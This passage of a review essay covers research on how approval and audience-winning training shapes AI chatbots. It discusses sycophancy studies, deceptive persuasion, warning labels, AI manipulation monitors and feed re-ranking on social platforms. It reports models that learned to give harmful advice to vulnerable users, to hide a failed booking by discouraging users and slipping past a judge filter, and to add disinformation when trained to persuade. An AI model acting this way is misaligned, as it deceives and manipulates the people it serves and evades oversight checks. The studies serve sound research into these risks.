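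The researchers also trained a model with 10% vulnerable users, then had it write out its reasoning before it replied. They gave it two versions, differing only in character traits, of a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier. It told the dependent version to take a small dose to get through the week and reminded the more open-minded version of the dangers of a relapse. The written reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its response.

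### Two attempts to prevent the harm

One possible remedy is to continue safety training while the model learns from ratings. Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could conclude that the remedy had worked.

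The researchers also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that removed harmful conversations from the training data. They tested several versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off
- a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples to avoid

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. For therapy-style chats and political questions, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

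The filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Williams and colleagues had expected the judge to catch this, because its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

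A filter removes only the harm its judge detects. User ratings then determine which of the remaining conversations the model imitates, so training favours whatever manipulation the judge misses. The judge in this experiment never changed. If a developer updated it after each failure, this might lead to something more like an arms race, with manipulation becoming subtler and judges stricter in turn, but the researchers did not test this.

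### How far the simulation applies

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

The simulated users also never learned from experience. A real traveller who arrived at the airport without a ticket would probably stop trusting the chatbot, and might stop using it. The experiment therefore shows how a model adapts to fixed rating habits, which is only half of a feedback loop. A version with real users would be expensive and could harm them. Williams and colleagues cite a study of human raters by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which similar training led models to mislead people about factual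 and coding questions.

The experiment also differs from OpenAI's update in that approval was the model's main reward, whereas GPT-4o had other reward signals that counteracted it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what approval alone encourages than of what a commercial chatbot will do.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

The loop strengthens itself only if people reward flattery with better ratings or more visits. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants either imagined themselves in a conflict and read one response, or discussed a real past conflict in a live chat. The response or chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The table shows the difference endorsement made.

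| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the response attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. People trusted a response less when they thought it came from AI rather than a person, but it affected their judgment just as much.

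The size of these effects is hard to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the comparison chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may therefore come from people accepting or resenting criticism, rather than from flattery. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral responses as approval.

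*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both results can be right. But the comparison with a neutral chatbot suggests that flattery distorts judgment less than the comparison with a critical one implies.

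### Whether people come back for more

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than the neutral group did by theirs, and this difference grew over time, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The sycophantic group did not become more certain of their views than the neutral group.

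By the end of the three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. Over a longer period, flattery could increase people's demand for it by making ordinary conversation seem less rewarding, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it does.

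Neither research team measured whether people return to a sycophantic chatbot of their own accord. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues set the schedule themselves. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

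This preference complicates OpenAI's plan to offer a choice of personalities, because many people might choose the flattering one. The loop could also strengthen without anyone changing their mind, because users who dislike flattery may leave. Suppose that 55 of a chatbot's 100 users prefer flattery. If the company trains for the majority and a third of the other 45 leave, 55 of the remaining 85 users, or 65%, prefer flattery. The next round of ratings will then favour flattery more strongly.

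### Ratings from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked at real ratings of its chatbot, Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

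The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message it had written, gave much lower ratings, and many of them expressed regret. This supports the idea that users can penalise a harm in their ratings only after they have noticed it.

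The data include only people who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response. Risky conversations also became more common during the year, rising sharply around June 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. New models may have behaved differently, but they may also have changed who used Claude, who gave ratings and how much people disclosed.

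### How training practice has changed

Sharma and colleagues say that developers now often train chatbots on artificial examples generated from written principles as well as on human feedback, which still plays a central role. They also tested one of the preference models used in training, which had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to see whether it rewards the same risky behaviour as users do.

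Researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 responses to each. They then used the preference model to select the best-scoring response from increasingly large samples. The share of risky responses among those selected hardly changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the model neither favoured nor penalised them. This kind of preference model therefore seems safer than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it does not correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the AI system that classified the responses was sometimes inconsistent.

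There is less evidence about how sycophantic the latest chatbots are. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and developers have since released newer ones. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

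These tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which predates the thumbs-based reward, and Cheng and colleagues found enough examples of it siding with people in the wrong to use in their experiments. The April update therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much from the text models first learn from. If much of it comes from that text, removing users' ratings from training would not eliminate it.

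## Language models trained to win audiences

Developers can use approval ratings to reward a chatbot for responses that people like. They can also reward a model for what people do after reading its messages, such as buying a product, backing a candidate or changing their minds. If this training makes one seller's messages more persuasive, rival sellers have a reason to train their own models, and customers have a reason to become harder to persuade.

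In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how training language models to win over an audience affects the models' honesty. The models became slightly better at winning over a simulated audience and, in most cases, more misleading. El and Zou use the title to describe competitive success that sacrifices safe and honest behaviour.

### Three contests for a simulated audience

In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the elections task, it wrote a short campaign speech based on the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou asked the model for messages that would win customers, votes or likes, but told it to stay faithful to the source.

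Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The characters were not typical shoppers or voters, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character compared two messages, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 sources per task, the model wrote two messages and the characters voted. The researchers then used one of two training methods:

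- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that won the vote, along with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and discards the loser.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the characters' comments. A vote does not reveal which parts of a pitch worked, and El and Zou hoped that the comments would.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. The table gives the share of contests that the trained version won, so 50% means no improvement.

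| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

### How much more misleading the models became

A third language model, GPT-4o, checked every message for particular problems. This table gives the percentage of messages in which it found them.

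| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
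| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest percentage increase, 188.6%. It rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's populist language rose by only 12.5% after rejection fine-tuning, but that is 3.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.1 points for disinformation. The 57.1% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is about five extra pitches in 1,024.

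Some of the changes affected only a small detail in a message. An article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, but one trained model's post gave the number as 80. Another trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

Win rates and misleading content did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often.

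El and Zou's abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, a run in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain from text feedback with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Those increases come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with text feedback. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, so the 6.3% figure does not mean that sales rose by 6.3%.

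### How reliable the measurements are

The grader counted a message as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. A true figure from elsewhere would therefore count, but an invented quotation would not. For misrepresentation, El and Zou asked the grader whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a slightly different question from whether the pitch itself was deceptive.

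They checked the grader by hand on 20 messages for each problem, ten with it and ten without. The grader was right about most of them but missed four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement. Ten clean messages are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged two in every hundred clean pitches would probably pass this test, yet its mistakes could account for most of the misrepresentation in the table. Those mistakes would explain the increase only if the grader made them more often on trained models' pitches.

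El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every case, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, but the other results were mixed. Average disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Of the 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, 13 showed an increase in harm and seven a decrease, whereas 18 showed an increase with the original audience. There is fairly consistent evidence that competition leads to exaggerated sales pitches and populist speeches, but weak evidence that it generally makes models less truthful.

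### Whether people prefer the trained pitches

In a separate test, 38 people compared pairs of pitches for 49 products. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training and the other after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated each choice as independent, although each person made about 24, so it may overstate how certain this result is.

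The test suggests that a company could use a simulated audience to improve its advertising for real customers. It does not show that customers reward deception. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024, far too few to explain a gain of six points. We would expect only one or two of the 49 trained pitches that people saw to misrepresent the product. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as clearer or more enthusiastic writing.

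### What the experiment leaves out

El and Zou describe their results as a possible "race to the bottom", but their experiment covers only one side of such a race because the audience did not learn. Its characters had no memory of earlier purchases, so they could not stop trusting a seller whose watch case turned out not to be silicone. They also could not check the messages, because they did not see the product description or news article. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information.

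The rivals also did not respond to each other. In training, each model's message competed against another message from the same model, and in testing it competed against one from the untrained version. A full arms race would need further rounds in which the loser also retrained. The win rate might then return to 50% while the misleading content remained, but the experiment does not show whether that content would keep increasing.

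Each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor. El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service, which accepted the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election task. They also point out that simulated customers will be realistic if AI agents do people's shopping.

### Training on people's changes of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models on how much real people changed their minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged seven exchanges. The researchers measured a chatbot's effect as the difference between its users' average final rating and that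 of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried two ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. One was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

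| Method, on open Llama models | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model improved commercial models much less, by an average of 0.6 points.

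Training a model on winning messages does not always make it less truthful. Imitating persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate, although El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, which also imitates winning messages, usually made models less honest. The Llama models may have improved because some of the conversations they imitated were by stronger models.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between the two versions. Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it reduced the share of the March version's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

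Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. False claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Persuasive chatbots can still produce many inaccurate claims as a by-product. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

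### Can human rivals keep up?

In an arms race, people who lose to a persuasive AI would study its methods and try to copy them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave skilled persuaders that chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study compared AI with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

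| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours in coaching, using a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only about one point, which was not statistically significant.

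The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People can therefore learn the AI's method but cannot type fast enough to use it. The obvious response is to use AI as well. If two campaigns both did so, they would be evenly matched again, but voters would receive many more claims from both.

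In another experiment, an AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

### Why audiences may be slow to learn

The people in these conversations were poor at detecting false claims, and they could not penalise the ones they missed. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

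*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how such delays affect an online shopper. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults at first. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and the shopper then discovers the fault at a rate γ, so if she keeps buying the product, she finds out that it is bad after an average of 1/ρ + 1/γ. If she would discover a fault in an ordinary bad product after an average of one week, gloss that lasts four weeks on average raises this to five weeks, and gloss that lasts a year on average raises it to 53 weeks.

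The platform can use data on similar customers to tell which products will seem glossy to a particular customer. Suppose that half of all products are good, and that half of the bad ones and none of the good ones are glossy. With the data, the platform can identify the glossy products, which are all bad, and knows that each of the others has a two-thirds chance of being good, up from one half. It can help the customer by steering her towards the others, or harm her by selling her the glossy products while they still look good.

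Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the extra information benefits the shopper if gloss wears off quickly, because the platform then earns little from glossy products. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform profits by promoting them, and the shopper ends up worse off than if the platform had known nothing. Adding more products then makes things worse, since the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

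The shopper learns sensibly from her own experience. Her only mistake is underestimating how much the platform knows, so she infers nothing from what it chooses to offer. Someone who treats a chatbot's arguments as a fair selection of the evidence would make the same mistake.

By this reasoning, learning should work best for sales among El and Zou's three tasks. A customer can feel whether a watch case is silicone when it arrives. A voter may wait years to find out whether a candidate was as good as the speech suggested, and a reader may never learn that the death toll in a post was wrong. This comparison extends the economic model, which covers products that people use repeatedly and not political messages.

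The persuasive effects faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. But people can forget an argument without learning to resist the next one. A campaign that reaches voters just before an election does not need a lasting effect, and one that can talk to them repeatedly could renew the effect. The researchers name repeated conversations as an open question.

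### Warnings before a conversation

Warnings could correct the shopper's mistake in the economic model by telling people that someone chose what they see for a purpose. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that such warnings work, at least at first.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

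A less specific warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference, and people's trust in AI generally did not fall significantly.

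The 48% figure comes from averaging the effects as percentages. When Orchinik and Rand averaged them in points, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The warning clearly helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the two calculations weight the studies and topics differently.

A related approach, inoculation, gives people practice at resisting persuasion. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces it to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that exposure to weakened arguments could prepare people for stronger ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. According to the paper, a 2010 review of experiments found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. This would be useful against a chatbot that can vary its arguments for each person.

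### AI assistants that watch for manipulation

Another AI system can also warn people during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that labels manipulative tactics such as flattery or false scarcity, highlights the words involved and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. They tested it with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards that aim than people who didn't.

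In an earlier trial with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that hardly anyone used a panel listing every tactic the chatbot had used so far, because it contained too much information. Short labels under each message worked better. Some participants ignored the explanations because the chatbot's manipulation was already obvious, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

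*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested a separate monitor that appears as a cartoon dog in the browser. A chatbot helped people plan a trip and research a presentation while steering some of their decisions. People followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without the monitor and 53.7% of the time when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. When they had to respond to each warning in writing, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from having no monitor. Neither version that briefed people beforehand significantly reduced the rate.

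The watchdog experiment is only weak evidence that one type of warning is better than another, even though its briefings failed and Orchinik and Rand's warning succeeded. It had only 150 people in five groups, too few to detect moderate effects, and it measured decisions rather than political opinions.

People resisted manipulation without reporting it. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never did, and those who received the successful warnings did not flag significantly more. Participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages, while following 77% of the recommendations that came with them. A company that relied on users' reports to find manipulative chatbots would miss most of the manipulation, even where its warnings were working.

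### Would the protection last?

People may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the effect of their disclosure could weaken with repeated exposure, but they did not test this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier computer security research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

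The persuaders in these experiments also had no chance to adapt to the warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately withheld from their chatbot which disclosure a person had seen, so that they could isolate the disclosure's effect. A campaign would have reason to adapt. It could collect conversations with people who had seen the warning and train a reward model to choose whatever still worked on them. The earlier experiment on chatbots trained for approval gives some reason to expect this to succeed, because when a filter blocked one form of manipulation, the model learned another that the filter missed.

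A monitor that learns could respond in turn. Suppose a persuader can use either statistics or personal stories, and an audience can guard against only one at a time. The table gives invented figures for the average change in opinion, in points.

| Persuader uses | Audience guards against statistics | Audience guards against stories |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 4 | 12 |
| Stories | 6 | 2 |

If the persuader uses statistics, the audience does best to guard against them. The persuader then switches to stories, the audience guards against those instead, and the persuader returns to statistics. This cycle can continue forever, like the outbidding between two creators. In equilibrium, the persuader uses statistics a third of the time and the audience guards against them five-sixths of the time. Opinion still moves by an average of 5.3 points, so the audience's learning limits the persuader's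 success but does not eliminate it.

The example has only two tactics, and a real persuader may be able to invent others. It also assumes that the audience wants to resist everything, whereas people want to accept good arguments and reject bad ones. A defence that makes them doubt both could leave them worse informed. Orchinik and Rand call for research on warnings that make people more discerning rather than more sceptical.

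### Persuaders that train against artificial targets

Several research teams have trained persuasive models by having them talk to other language models, but in the following three studies only the persuader learns.

- *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader after each argument according to how far the target's attitude moves.
- *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model against one larger Llama model and found that it also became better at persuading models from two other developers.
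- *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained persuaders against targets that changed their beliefs in different ways. The persuaders improved against almost every type of target, and all three trained models did better than GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model.

These results make it less likely that a persuader's skill depends on one target's peculiarities, and variety in training seems to make the skill more general. To find out what happens when the target learns too, researchers would have to retrain both sides in turn and test each new persuader against earlier targets as well as the latest one. If the persuader beat the latest target but did worse than before against earlier ones, the two sides would probably be cycling. If it beat them all by a growing margin, it would be improving faster than the targets.

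## Attempts to weaken the loop through ranking targets and law

Warnings and monitors help people resist a persuasive system without changing what its developers reward. A platform can also change that reward by ranking posts on something other than engagement, and a government can require it to. The case for doing so is stronger if engagement ranking shows people posts they would not choose for themselves. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Twitter (now X).

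### What Twitter's ranking added to people's feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as the chance that someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

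In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's personalised feed while hiding them from the person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so a difference between the two feeds reflects the ranking rather than the choice of accounts.

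The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
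| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the personalised feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. All the differences in the table remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

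Overall, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison also misses some long-term effects of the ranking, because people may follow an account that the algorithm once showed them, as the later experiment on X found. Like the earlier field experiments on viewers, it also cannot detect changes in what authors write, because those would affect both feeds.

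### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20, with ties broken at random. This analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

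Suppose a reader's ten tweets include four attacks on her opponents, three attacks on her own side and three tweets about football. She rejects the attacks on her own side and gets three more football tweets instead. The number of hostile tweets falls from seven to four, but all four attack her opponents. In the study, the new feed did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made readers feel about either side.

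Ranking by stated preference may keep much of the incentive to attack opponents that European parties complained about to Facebook, because a politician's attacks would still please her own supporters.

Each of the 20 tweets could receive only one of three scores, so ties were common and the rule for breaking them had a large effect on the feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and no extra content from the reader's own side.

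Both versions could only rearrange about 20 tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to pick. A real platform would have many more tweets to choose from, but it would usually have to predict what people say they want from a small number of surveys. The people who wrote the tweets also could not adapt to the new feed, because it used tweets they had already written.

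### Re-ranking feeds that people really use

To measure how a different ranking affects attitudes, researchers have to change the feeds people use every day. Several teams worked with Meta to do this on Facebook and Instagram. They removed reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or switched them to a chronological feed. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. But in the 2025 experiment on X described earlier, feelings towards opponents shifted by about two points after only ten days.

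Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to one of five new rankings or to a control group with ordinary feeds. A panel of experts helped choose three of the methods through a competition. The table shows how much each one reduced an index of polarisation, in standard deviations.

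| Method | Change to the feed | Reduction in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults and outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
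| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | 0.044 |

The index combined how warmly people felt towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they would be having friends who supported the other side. It fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five methods. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

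The evidence for this effect is moderate. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in polarisation, time spent on the platforms and people's experience of them, which were three of their ten planned main outcomes. They found none in empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. If a ranking had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result at the significance level they reported for polarisation. All five methods moved the index in the same direction, but they share one control group, so this is less convincing than five separate experiments would be. The result is more credible because it is close to that of the 2025 experiment.

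Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The final survey had only 3,739 responses. They report that those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

People spent about 19 seconds more per day on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, so the paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", is accurate only for X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the experiment does not cover mobile apps, where most people use social media.

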